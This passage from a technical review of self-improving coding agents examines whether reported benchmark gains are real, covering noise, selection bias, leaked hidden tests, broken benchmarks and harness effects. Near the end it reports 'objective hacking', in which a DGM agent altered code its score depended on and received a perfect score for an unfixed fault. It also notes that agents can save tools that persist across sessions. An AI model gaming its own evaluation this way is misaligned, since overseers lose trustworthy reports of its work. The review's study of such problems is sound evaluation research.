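Some released agents can also gain new tools while running. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents. Six, including mini-SWE-agent, fix their tools at the start of a session. Cline can connect and disconnect tool servers during a session through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. Google's Gemini CLI runs a separate program to discover tools, and OpenCode loads custom ones from its configuration directories. Codex CLI rebuilds its list of tools before every call to the model, so a tool added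 mid-task can be available at the next step.

These mechanisms work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the tool. An agent that can load tools may never decide to write one, and a product may restrict which files its agent can change. But an agent with permission to write to OpenCode's configuration directories could save a tool there and still have it in the next session, which would count as self-modification even under the stricter definition.

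## Measuring whether the modified agent is better

A tool that an agent saves for later may help it, hinder it or make no difference. Researchers usually find out by comparing benchmark scores before and after the change. SICA's and the DGM's scores more than doubled, but most of those scores were measured on the same tasks that guided the search.

### The headline gains

| Result | Tasks | Before | After | Tasks also used in the search |
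|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 17% | 53% | all |
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 200, in stages | 20.0% | 50.0% | all |
| DGM, Polyglot subset | 50 | 14.0% | 38.0% | all |
| DGM, full Polyglot | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% | about a quarter |

Robeyns and colleagues drew 50 tasks at random and ran every version of SICA on them. The 53 percent score came from the version from round 14, and the last version scored 51 percent. The starting score is probably low for the model. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that their five-minute limit lowered it, since an agent that rewrites whole files often runs out of time. Part of the gain therefore comes from greater speed, which would hardly raise the score on a benchmark with a looser limit.

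The DGM's best agent passed through all three stages of testing (10, 60 and 200 tasks) and solved 50 percent of the 200. OpenHands, a hand-built agent, solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The two agents differ by only two tasks, which is effectively a tie, so the DGM had roughly caught up with a good hand-built agent. The comparison favours the DGM a little, because its search selected the best agent by its score on these tasks.

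On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on a small subset and then tested the base agent and the best agent on the full benchmark. The best agent solved 19 of the 50 subset tasks and 69 of all 225. If it solved the same number of subset tasks both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6 percent. The same assumption gives the base agent 25 of those 175, or 14.3 percent. The score roughly doubled, then, on tasks that the search had barely used. But the best agent scored about nine points lower on those tasks than on the subset. The base agent did equally well on both, so the subset was evidently not easier, and the search probably caused the nine-point gap.

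These results are all old for this field. Zhang and colleagues' paper came out at ICLR in 2026, but SICA and the DGM ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Large gains have since appeared with a newer model. On Ren and colleagues' 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the HGM raised the score from 60.0 to 88.3 percent and solved one more task than the DGM.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task drawn at random, and researchers test it once on each of $n$ tasks. The 95 percent margin of error is roughly

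$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When an agent's true success rate is near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error for its measured rate is about 14 percentage points with 50 tasks, 7 with 200 and 4 with 500.

Part of this margin comes from which tasks happen to be in the sample. The rest comes from the agent, which can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this second part with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. With nothing changed between runs, scores on the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. (The DGM ran its models at temperature 1.)

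Those runs covered all 500 tasks. On 50 similar tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 4.7, and two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 5 points.

Running both agents on the same tasks removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks. It also allows a simple test, which Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, build into their method for accepting changes. The test ignores every task on which the two agents had the same result. If the new agent gained $g$ tasks and lost $l$, the test gives the chance of doing at least that well by tossing a fair coin for each:

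$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(g+l, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ge g\right].$$

In He's reanalysis, the typical DGM edit repaired about seven tasks and broke six. If each of those tasks had been equally likely to be repaired or broken, a result at least that good would occur half the time. For an edit that repaired twelve tasks and broke two, the chance would be below 1 percent.

Repeat runs average out the agent's randomness, but detecting small gains takes many of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. At the DGM's cost of $350 per 60 tasks, nine runs of a single agent on all 500 tasks would cost about $26,000, more than the entire DGM search.

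Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search itself, running it three times on Polyglot. The best scores averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is consistent with individual scores of 38, 42 and 42 percent on 50 tasks. The DGM therefore reaches about 40 percent on this subset fairly reliably, which rules out a single lucky search. But if all three searches picked their winners on the same 50 tasks, their agreement is weak evidence about performance on other tasks. The 30.7 percent score on the full benchmark is far below the range of these three runs. Zhang and colleagues report no such repeats for the SWE-bench run.

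### The best of many scores

Choosing the highest of many scores makes chance a bigger problem. If ten agents each have a true success rate of 45 percent and each is tested on 50 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 7 points. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be near 56 percent even though the agents are equally good.

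That figure assumes the ten scores are independent. If all the agents attempt the same 50 tasks, an easy or hard set affects them all, and their scores differ only because of variation between runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the best score would be near 52 percent. In either case, the winner would score about 45 percent on average in a second test on new tasks.

Real agents also differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two parts with a standard statistical model. If true success rates have a spread of $s$ and measurement noise has a spread of $e$, the best of $K$ scores overstates the winner's true rate by an average of

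$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten). If $s$ and $e$ are both 7 points, the best of ten agents scores about 15 points above the average, and about half of that lead is real.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics, then tested the resulting versions on 600 items that had played no part in proposing or selecting changes. The final score overstated accuracy on these held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the search used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. With 64 items, about as many as the DGM's standard 60 tasks, the gap averaged about 7 points in the later rounds. Instructions are much simpler than an agent's code, so this figure may not carry over, but it is close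 to the nine-point gap on Polyglot.

The DGM's third stage of testing on SWE-bench partly corrects for lucky scores, because an agent that was lucky on the first 60 tasks will tend to score lower on the next 140. But the first 60 still count towards the final score, and the search compares agents by their 200-task scores, so some inflation remains.

ELITE avoids this bias because it runs no benchmark tasks during its search, so its 85.6 percent on SWE-bench Pro can't come from picking a version with a lucky score. The DGM and the HGM score higher by only one or two tasks in 60, a gap that could easily come from picking lucky versions.

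### What SICA's scores support

SICA's scores on the 50 bug reports fall into three stretches:

| Rounds | Scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 17, 14, 17, 22 | 17.5 |
| 4–8 | 38, 30, 37, 33, 27 | 33.0 |
| 9–15 | 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53, 51 | 44.6 |

The last seven versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the first four, and even the worst of the last seven beat the best of the first four. Grouping the versions by where the scores jump exaggerates the difference slightly, but the overall rise is too large to be chance. The averages suggest a gain of about 27 points on these tasks, smaller than the 36 points between the first score and the best one, and they don't depend on one lucky run.

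The exact margins are uncertain because 50 pass-or-fail tasks can only produce even percentages, and many of the published scores are odd numbers. Some scores may be averages over repeated attempts, or come from fewer than 50 completed tasks.

It is much harder to tell how much an individual tool helped. The score was 44 percent in round 12, 27 percent in round 13 and 53 percent in round 14. Round 14's narrower parsing is unlikely to account for the whole 26-point rise, especially since that version was probably built on an older agent than round 13's.

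The symbol locator from round 9 has a similar problem. Robeyns and colleagues credit it with improvements beyond SICA's own test of finding symbols, and the bug-fixing score rose from 27 to 47 percent in that round. But 27 was the lowest score since round 3, which makes the jump look bigger. The round 9 agent may also have been built from an earlier agent than round 8's. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the agent from round 6 had a slightly higher utility, and it had scored 37 percent. If round 9 started from that agent, the locator's gain would be 10 points, about one standard error for the difference between two scores on 50 tasks.

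The next three versions scored between 44 and 46 percent, so something had probably improved by round 9. The locator is a reasonable candidate, but one score before it and one after are weak evidence.

### Hidden tests in the diagnosis

Benchmarks hide their tests so that an agent has to solve the problem instead of working backwards from the tests. But in the DGM, o1 receives the hidden tests for a failed task before it proposes a change to the agent, and the new version may then be tested on the same task.

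The most obvious leak would be a harness that contains the fix for a particular Django bug. A subtler one would be general advice that happens to suit these tests, such as always preserving the exact wording of error messages. An engineer might see nothing wrong with that change because the advice is sensible, but it could still raise the score more on the search tasks than on other work.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hard-coded solutions. They inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that the agent had memorised particular tests. They also argue that the changes are general because they often help with other tasks and other models.

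Inspecting the patches gives convincing evidence against the crude leak, since none of the printed patches contains code for individual bugs. It is less useful for detecting the subtle leak, which may not look suspicious. Transfer to other tasks shows that some of the improvement is general, but not how much of the 30-point gain would remain on unseen bug reports from similar projects.

The 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks outside the 200 that the DGM used offered a direct test. At the DGM's testing costs, running the base agent and the best agent on all 300 would have cost about $3,500, roughly a sixth of the cost of the search. These tasks would also have broadened the test, because the DGM's 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them are from Django.

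Sun and colleagues point out that a search can adapt to a set of tasks through the scores alone, even if the test files are hidden, because each new proposal depends on what did well before. Their guarantee requires an evaluation set independent of everything that shaped the search. The search may learn only whether the system accepted a change, not any scores or results for individual tasks.

Under those conditions, their method REUSE can use the same evaluation set in every round. It requires stronger evidence as rounds and accepted changes add up, to account for everything the search could have learned from earlier decisions. In a trial on a classification problem, up to 20.7 percent of the changes accepted by competing rules, which included imitations of SICA's and the DGM's, were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was within 0.04 points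 of the best competitor's, so accepting some bad changes did little lasting damage in that trial.

The guarantee would require a lot of evaluation for coding agents. Sun and colleagues used evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, which are quick to score in classification. Their formula implies that if two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, REUSE could reliably detect only gains of at least about 18 points with 60 tasks, or 10 points with 200. These figures are for a single candidate in the first round, and later rounds are stricter. For most teams, it is more practical to let the search use whatever scores it needs and keep a separate set of tasks for one final comparison.

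### Faults in the benchmarks

Even a clean comparison depends on tests that accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), which is about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

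Most of the faulty tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features the report didn't ask for. An agent can fix the described bug and still fail these tasks.

OpenAI also found that newer models have memorized parts of the benchmark. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter was introduced around that version. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the human-written fixes for two other tasks, and GPT-5.2 did the same for a third. All four tasks are among the DGM's 200.

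These findings make the scores hard to interpret as levels of skill, but they don't invalidate SICA's and the DGM's gains. A test that rejects correct repairs lowers the agent's score both before and after the change, so it is more likely to hide an improvement than to produce a false one. Memorised fixes can't explain the rise on their own, because each system used the same models throughout. But a model that has memorised a fix still needs a working editor to apply it, so a better harness could also make memorised answers easier to use. The audit doesn't show how much the models in these two systems had memorised, because OpenAI tested much newer ones.

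The audit matters more for agents near the top of the scale. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent. If faulty tests block many of the remaining tasks, a gain of a point or two may just mean that an agent has guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Live-SWE-agent's 79.2 percent is near the top, while the DGM's 50 percent is well below it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check too little and pass an incomplete repair. The engineers identified insufficient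 checking as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1 percent.

Weak tests are especially dangerous for a system that selects on scores, because they can reward an edit that makes the agent stop early with half a repair. If Ren and colleagues' 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks are typical of the benchmark, about 18 of them are broken. In that case the HGM's agent, which failed only seven tasks, must have passed at least 11 broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memory could all have helped it pass them, or the 60 tasks may include fewer broken ones than average. The rise from 60.0 to 88.3 percent probably still reflects a better agent, but the final figure does not mean that it correctly repaired 88 percent of the problems.

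### A measurement procedure

For a team that wants to know whether its agent has improved itself, the following steps deal with most of these problems.

1. **Reserve the final tasks before the search begins.** Two hundred is a reasonable minimum for detecting large gains. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Take the tasks from projects that the search will not use, and prefer private tasks or ones newer than the model's training data.
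2. **Check the tests.** Ask engineers to look for requirements missing from the task description and for incomplete repairs that would pass. Remove faulty tasks before any agent runs on them.
3. **Measure the noise.** Run the unchanged base agent several times on the search tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that published figures for variation between runs don't apply to every set-up, so each team should measure its own.
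4. **Keep the final tasks out of the search.** Neither the model that proposes changes nor the agent that writes them should see the tasks, logs, tests or scores.
5. **Choose one agent and freeze its code.** Make the choice from the search scores alone. Testing the top five agents on the final tasks and reporting the best would bring the selection bias back.
6. **Run both agents under the same conditions.** Use the same model version, time limit and spending limit for the base agent and the chosen agent. Run each at least three times on every task, and alternate between them in case the model provider's service changes.
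7. **Report the difference and its margin.** Include the number of tasks gained and lost, as well as the cost and time per task. If the result guides another round of changes, use new tasks for the next final test.

The function below calculates the gain and a 95 percent interval. It takes each agent's success rate on each task, averaged over the repeat runs, and repeatedly resamples the tasks to see how much the average difference varies.

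```python
import random

def paired_gain(base, final, draws=10_000):
    gaps = [final[task] - base[task] for task in base]
    n = len(gaps)
    means = sorted(
        sum(random.choices(gaps, k=n)) / n for _ in range(draws))
    low, high = means[int(0.025 * draws)], means[int(0.975 * draws)]
    return sum(gaps) / n, low, high
```

Suppose the original and modified agents each run once on 200 tasks. If the modified agent solves 60 tasks that the original failed and fails 20 that the original solved, it has improved by 20 percentage points, give or take about 8. Detecting a smaller gain requires more tasks. If the two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, a team would need about 620 tasks, with each agent running once per task, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gain.

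## Finding out what produced the gain

A fair test on held-out tasks can show that a modified agent is better, but not which of its changes made it better. It may have better tools, or it may make more attempts at each task. The changes may have repaired a fault that no one would leave in a working product, or they may suit only the model and benchmark used in the search. Several of these causes can operate at once. Knowing which ones did helps a team decide whether to run a similar search. A team whose agent already has a good editor gains little from a search that mainly repairs bad ones, and a team that wants three attempts per task can write the loop itself.

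Zhou and colleagues call for matched comparisons that separate real improvement from the effects of extra attempts, extra computation and familiarity with the test cases. SICA and the DGM lack a full set of these comparisons, but their published scores provide some of the same evidence.

### More attempts per task

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent makes three attempts at a task and submits the patch that does best on the project's existing tests. The base agent makes one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success and the agent always recognised a correct patch, three attempts with the original tools would solve

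$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 48.8\%$$

of the tasks, which is almost exactly the DGM's final score. But this is an upper limit. Some tasks are much harder than others, so an agent that fails once will often fail again, and existing tests can't always tell a correct patch from a wrong one. If the base agent solved the same fifth of the tasks every time, three attempts would still give 20 percent.

The order of the changes gives a better estimate. Agent 24 had the new editor and the patch check but not the three-patch loop, and it already solved 40.5 percent of the 200 tasks. The remaining 9.5 points came with later changes, which include the summary of long histories as well as the loop. Multiple candidate patches therefore probably account for no more than a third of the 30-point gain. (Agent 24 could already start again if its first attempt changed nothing but tests, so retries may have helped it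 a little too.)

A more direct test would give the base agent as much money per task as the best agent spends, to use on repeated attempts with the same method of choosing among them. A score near 50 percent would mean that the search had mostly found a way to spend more, while a score near 20 percent would point to the tools. Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their baselines change how the search produces agents, not how much an agent may spend on a task.

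SICA passes a rough version of the test. Between the starting agent and the last version, the share of bug reports it solved rose from 17 to 51 percent, while the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time fell from 130 to 115 seconds. Robeyns and colleagues averaged cost and time over all four benchmarks, so spending on bug reports alone may have risen, but higher spending is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain.

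A newer paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), compares harness evolution with test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each task without changing the model, and gives both the same budgets for feedback and inference. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) started from a 142-line harness that allowed 12 steps per task and had a model improve it in several ways. They then tested each version with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 unused tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of bug reports from Python projects.

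| Version | Tasks solved (of 40) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 2 | 114,800 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 |
| Written rules added to the prompt | 1 | 60,500 |
| All modules rewritten at once | 17 | 451,600 |
| One module changed at a time, with checks | 16 | 46,700 |

Three attempts did no better than one because they usually failed the same way, by reading large files until the steps ran out. The version in the last row shortens old output, shows files in sections and prevents the agent from finishing with an empty patch. It solved eight times as many tasks as the starting harness with less than half the tokens, so extra tokens can't explain its gain. The source of the full rewrite's gain is less clear. It raised the limit from 12 steps to 28 and used nearly four times as many tokens as the starting harness, so some of its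 gain may come from longer attempts.

The experiment is small, and its choice of starting agent favours the evolved harnesses. An agent that fills its context and then stops will fail however often it tries. Repeated attempts would probably help a reasonable starting agent more, so the next thing to check is how good the starting agent is.

### A weak starting agent

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's base agent and its best SWE-bench agent with two models that were not used in the search. In the base agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of the 200 tasks and o3-mini solved 23.0 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, had solved 20.0 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer and stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did no better, probably because the base agent's harness was limiting the score. In the evolved agent the scores differed much more, with Claude 3.7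 Sonnet at 59.5 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.0 and o3-mini at 33.0.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported a score of 62.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, from single attempts in a simple harness built around a shell and a string-replacement editor. That score covers the whole benchmark rather than the DGM's 200 tasks, so the gap of about three points between it and the evolved agent's score means little. But the base agent scored more than 40 points below Anthropic's figure. With this model, the search seems to have raised a severely limited agent to roughly the level of a simple human-made one, and the evolved agent needed several attempts per task to reach that level.

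The DGM still deserves some credit for fixing the handicap without a person pointing it out. But the 40-point gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help an agent that started with a working editor.

The five-minute limit handicapped SICA. Running its first and last versions with a limit of, say, 30 minutes would show how much of the gain came from working faster. Faster editing helps users who are waiting for the agent, but it matters less to those who leave it running overnight.

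Gains are smaller when the starting agent is better. As described earlier, ELITE gained 25.6 points starting from an agent like the DGM's and 11.6 starting from mini-swe-agent, though with different models. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark, HarnessOpt-Bench, in which a simple harness that a model had improved still trailed OpenCode, a mature human-made agent, when both used the same model and tasks.

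There is also evidence that self-modification can do more than repair defects in the starting harness. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) applies a single method of self-modification to eight programming languages and three models, and compares each evolved harness with its minimal starting harness and with mini-SWE-agent. On held-out tasks, the evolved harness beat both in most combinations of language and model, but two groups of combinations showed no gain. Mini-SWE-agent is simple, but people designed it to work well, so beating it means more than beating an agent that must retype whole files.

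### Fit to one model or benchmark

The table shows the DGM's results with other models and benchmarks, along with the two original results for comparison. Scores are percentages, measured on 200 SWE-bench tasks and the full Polyglot benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Base agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
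| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models and benchmarks, which is a fair description of the SWE-bench agent. It helped two new models, and on Polyglot it came within four tasks of the agent that had evolved there, even though its own search included no Polyglot exercises. A harness full of tricks for Django bugs would not have done that. But the tests with other models are weaker evidence than they look, because they reuse the 200 tasks that guided the search. They show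 that the harness suits other models but don't test whether it works on other bug reports.

The Polyglot agent's results don't support the claim that it generalizes. With the two Claude models, it gained about three tasks out of 225, well within the variation between runs. The base agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than the evolved agent with o3-mini, so changing the model would have raised the score as much as the search did.

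Polyglot exercises mostly involve a single file, so overwriting it is less of a burden than in a large repository. The base agent seems to have held back only o3-mini on these tasks, and the search found changes that compensated. We can't tell from the published scores what o3-mini was doing wrong. The evolved Polyglot agent is also allowed three attempts, but if extra attempts helped on their own, the Claude models should have gained from them too.

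The Polyglot agent's result on SWE-bench is also modest. A gain of 4.5 points is nine tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran another search using only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than the agent evolved on all six. It still clearly beat the base agent and Aider on those other languages, so most of its gain was not specific to Python. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* similarly reports that its evolved harnesses share a core that works across languages, but that each also has a part built around one language's development tools, which must be developed separately for each language.

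Later experiments show that a search can easily produce changes that fit only its own tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a search that used 50 tasks and kept 450 others for testing. After the feedback began to include the agent's own comments on its difficulties, the score on the 50 tasks rose to 66.0 percent, but the score on the other 450 dropped to 55.8 percent. The search needed further safeguards to produce changes that also helped on other tasks.

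Xia and colleagues ran an earlier method, Meta-Harness, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The modified harness gained 2.0 points on those tasks but scored 4.1 points below the unmodified one on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks from other repositories. Shah and Kathrotia describe another case, in which unrestricted self-modification got the best score on its development tasks but more than doubled the tokens used per task and brought almost no gain on other benchmarks.

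Changes can also carry over well to other models. The harnesses in *FreeEvolve* (2026) still beat the base harness by an average of 5.3 points when used unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Shah and Kathrotia moved their harnesses to Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger model than the one used in their search. It solved 4 of the 40 tasks with the starting harness, 15 with the harness changed one module at a time, and 12 with the full rewrite, which had been slightly ahead with the weaker model.

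Argon's results resemble those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the DGM's base agent. In both cases, the stronger model was not much better than the weaker one in the poor starting harness, and it needed a repair to the harness to perform closer to its ability. Even after the repair, Argon solved one task fewer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the 12-step limit may still have lowered its score.

### Crediting the tools

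Any gain that remains after these checks may come from better tools, but showing that requires testing the tools themselves. The simplest test is an ablation, which removes one component from the finished agent and measures how much performance drops. If two tools do the same job, removing either one can have little effect because the other is still there. Adding each component on its own to the base agent can show that such tools are useful.

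The editor is the most obvious explanation for the DGM's gain on SWE-bench, but the evidence is mixed. Agent 24 scored 40.5 percent with an editor that can view files by line range and replace unique strings, and the simple human-made harness that worked well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same type of editor. However, the Polyglot agent also has these features and reached only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench. It should have gained much more if the editor accounted for most of the improvement.

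Three explanations could reconcile the two results. The Polyglot editor kept its command for overwriting files, so the model may have gone on using it. The loop around the attempts was written for Polyglot's exercises and may have worked badly on large repositories. The patch check, which only the SWE-bench agent has, may also have mattered more than it seems, because an agent that often submits an empty patch can improve a great deal just by detecting this. To find out, Zhang and colleagues could have added only the SWE-bench editor to the base agent. At the DGM's testing costs, running that agent on all 200 tasks would have cost about $1,200, compared with $22,000 for the search.

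Xia and colleagues did run such tests for their own system, TransHarness, which adds advice rather than tools in the narrow sense. A language model compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a piece of advice and a trigger that determines when the harness inserts it. For example, after an agent's own tests pass, the harness may prompt it to check whether those tests cover every requirement of the task. In one case, this led the agent to write a test for a feature it had overlooked and fix the bug it revealed.

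With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE-agent, the full system raised the DeepSWE score from 73.2 to 76.4 percent. The ablations changed one aspect at a time:

| Version | Score (%) | Failures repaired (points) | Successes broken (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Same advice, given at the first opportunity | 72.6 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Fixed correction instead of a prompt to re-check | 65.5 | 8.8 | 16.5 |

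Advice given too early repaired nearly as many failures but disrupted more attempts that would have succeeded. The first two versions contain the same advice, so a list of the system's features could not have shown this difference. The full system's three-point gain is small enough to be chance, but the 11-point difference between the first and last rows is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that giving a capable model instructions is riskier than giving it things to check.

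### Tasks on which a better harness did not help

Changing its harness helped SICA much less on LiveCodeBench, a set of short competitive programming problems, than on bug fixing. Its bug-fixing score tripled, while its LiveCodeBench score rose from 65 to 71 percent. That is about three more of the 50 problems solved, and the score had been as low as 54 percent along the way.

The calculator, checkers and reasoning prompts that SICA added barely changed the scores in the separate run on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

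Robeyns and colleagues describe this as saturation, because o3-mini already does well on such questions. But the starting agent scored about seven points below o3-mini's average on its own, so SICA might have gained several points just by passing every question to o3-mini and returning its answer unchanged.

An AIME question is a few lines long, with no repository to search, no file to edit and no long history to shorten, so the tools that helped with bug reports are of no use. Success depends on whether the model can find the argument. Robeyns and colleagues conclude that there seem to be limits to what an agent can achieve by changing only the code around a model. Their null result is consistent with the DGM's transfer tests, where the gains were large when the harness had been the obstacle and close to zero otherwise.

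### Whether stronger models still benefit

If a good harness mainly removes obstacles, its value might shrink as models learn to work around them. Studies of human-made harnesses partly support this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares OpenCode with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode led by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The lead did not shrink steadily in every model family, perhaps because a model has to be reasonably capable before it can use a complex harness.

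*LongHarness Bench* (2026) uses tasks that require reasoning over very long inputs, and compares each model's direct answers with its results in several harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose 38.5 points in its best harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose 8, from 60 to 68 percent. On individual tasks, a harness could change GPT-5.6 Sol's score much more, in either direction. When the task was to find an unusual memo in a large collection, Mini-SWE-agent raised the score from 44 to 100 percent, and OpenCode lowered it to 10 percent.

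Two harnesses running the same strong model can score 90 points apart on a single task. That gap shows how large the gain from a better harness can be, but people built both harnesses, so it doesn't show that an agent would find the gain by modifying its own harness.

The gain from self-modification also depends on simple arithmetic. Xia and colleagues write the change in score as

$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q,$$

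where $p_0$ is the share of tasks solved before the change, $r$ the chance that the change repairs a failure and $q$ the chance that it breaks a success. Suppose a change repairs 40 percent of failures and breaks 10 percent of successes. Its effect then depends heavily on where the agent starts:

| Score before | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.0 | 2.0 | +30.0 |
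| 75% | 10.0 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 85% | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 |

The same edit that takes a weak agent from 20 to 50 percent would make a very good one worse. Small gains with strong models therefore mean that a search for improvements to a strong agent must avoid damage much more carefully than the DGM had to. They don't prove that the changes have become less useful.

Xia and colleagues tested TransHarness with three open models from 2026, each in a lightweight harness and in its developer's own harness. They built the interventions from SWE-bench Pro tasks and tested them on DeepSWE and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Scores rose in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by between 1.1 and 7.9 points. The 95 percent intervals for the two highest-scoring combinations include zero, so neither gain is certain on its own. The consistent gains across all 12 are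 more persuasive, although the combinations share models and tasks and are not independent tests. The number of tasks used to build the interventions also mattered. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE-agent, versions built from 25 or 50 tasks lowered the DeepSWE score, and only those built from 75 or 100 raised it.

These models were already strong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.2 percent on DeepSWE before any change, compared with 74.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It moved ahead of Astra with TransHarness, but Xia and colleagues did not build interventions for Astra, so the comparison does not show whether Astra would improve too.

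The DeepSWE scores before and after the changes also put the size of the gains in perspective:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 → 69.0 | 55.8 → 63.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 → 67.3 | 60.2 → 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 → 76.4 | 70.8 → 75.2 |

The largest gain, 7.9 points, came from the harness with the lowest starting score. Even after that gain, the Qwen model scored lower than it had in plain mini-SWE-agent, as did GLM after its own harness was improved. For both models, switching to another free harness would have raised the DeepSWE score more than improving the developer's own harness did.

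The best harness depends on the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27 of 45 hard tasks in each of two runs with OpenCode, but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. Across seven models, OpenCode's lead or deficit varied more than chance would readily explain, and for some models one harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as another. A team should therefore try a few existing harnesses with its own model and tasks before paying for a search, and start the search from the best of them.

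## When a change gamed the evaluation, and how to catch it

A score can rank harnesses only if it measures the agent's work. An agent that edits its own harness may be able to change code that the score depends on, and so raise its score without fixing the problem the score is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. In a side experiment with the DGM, they saw one agent get a perfect score for fixing a fault that it had not fixed.

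### Invented test results

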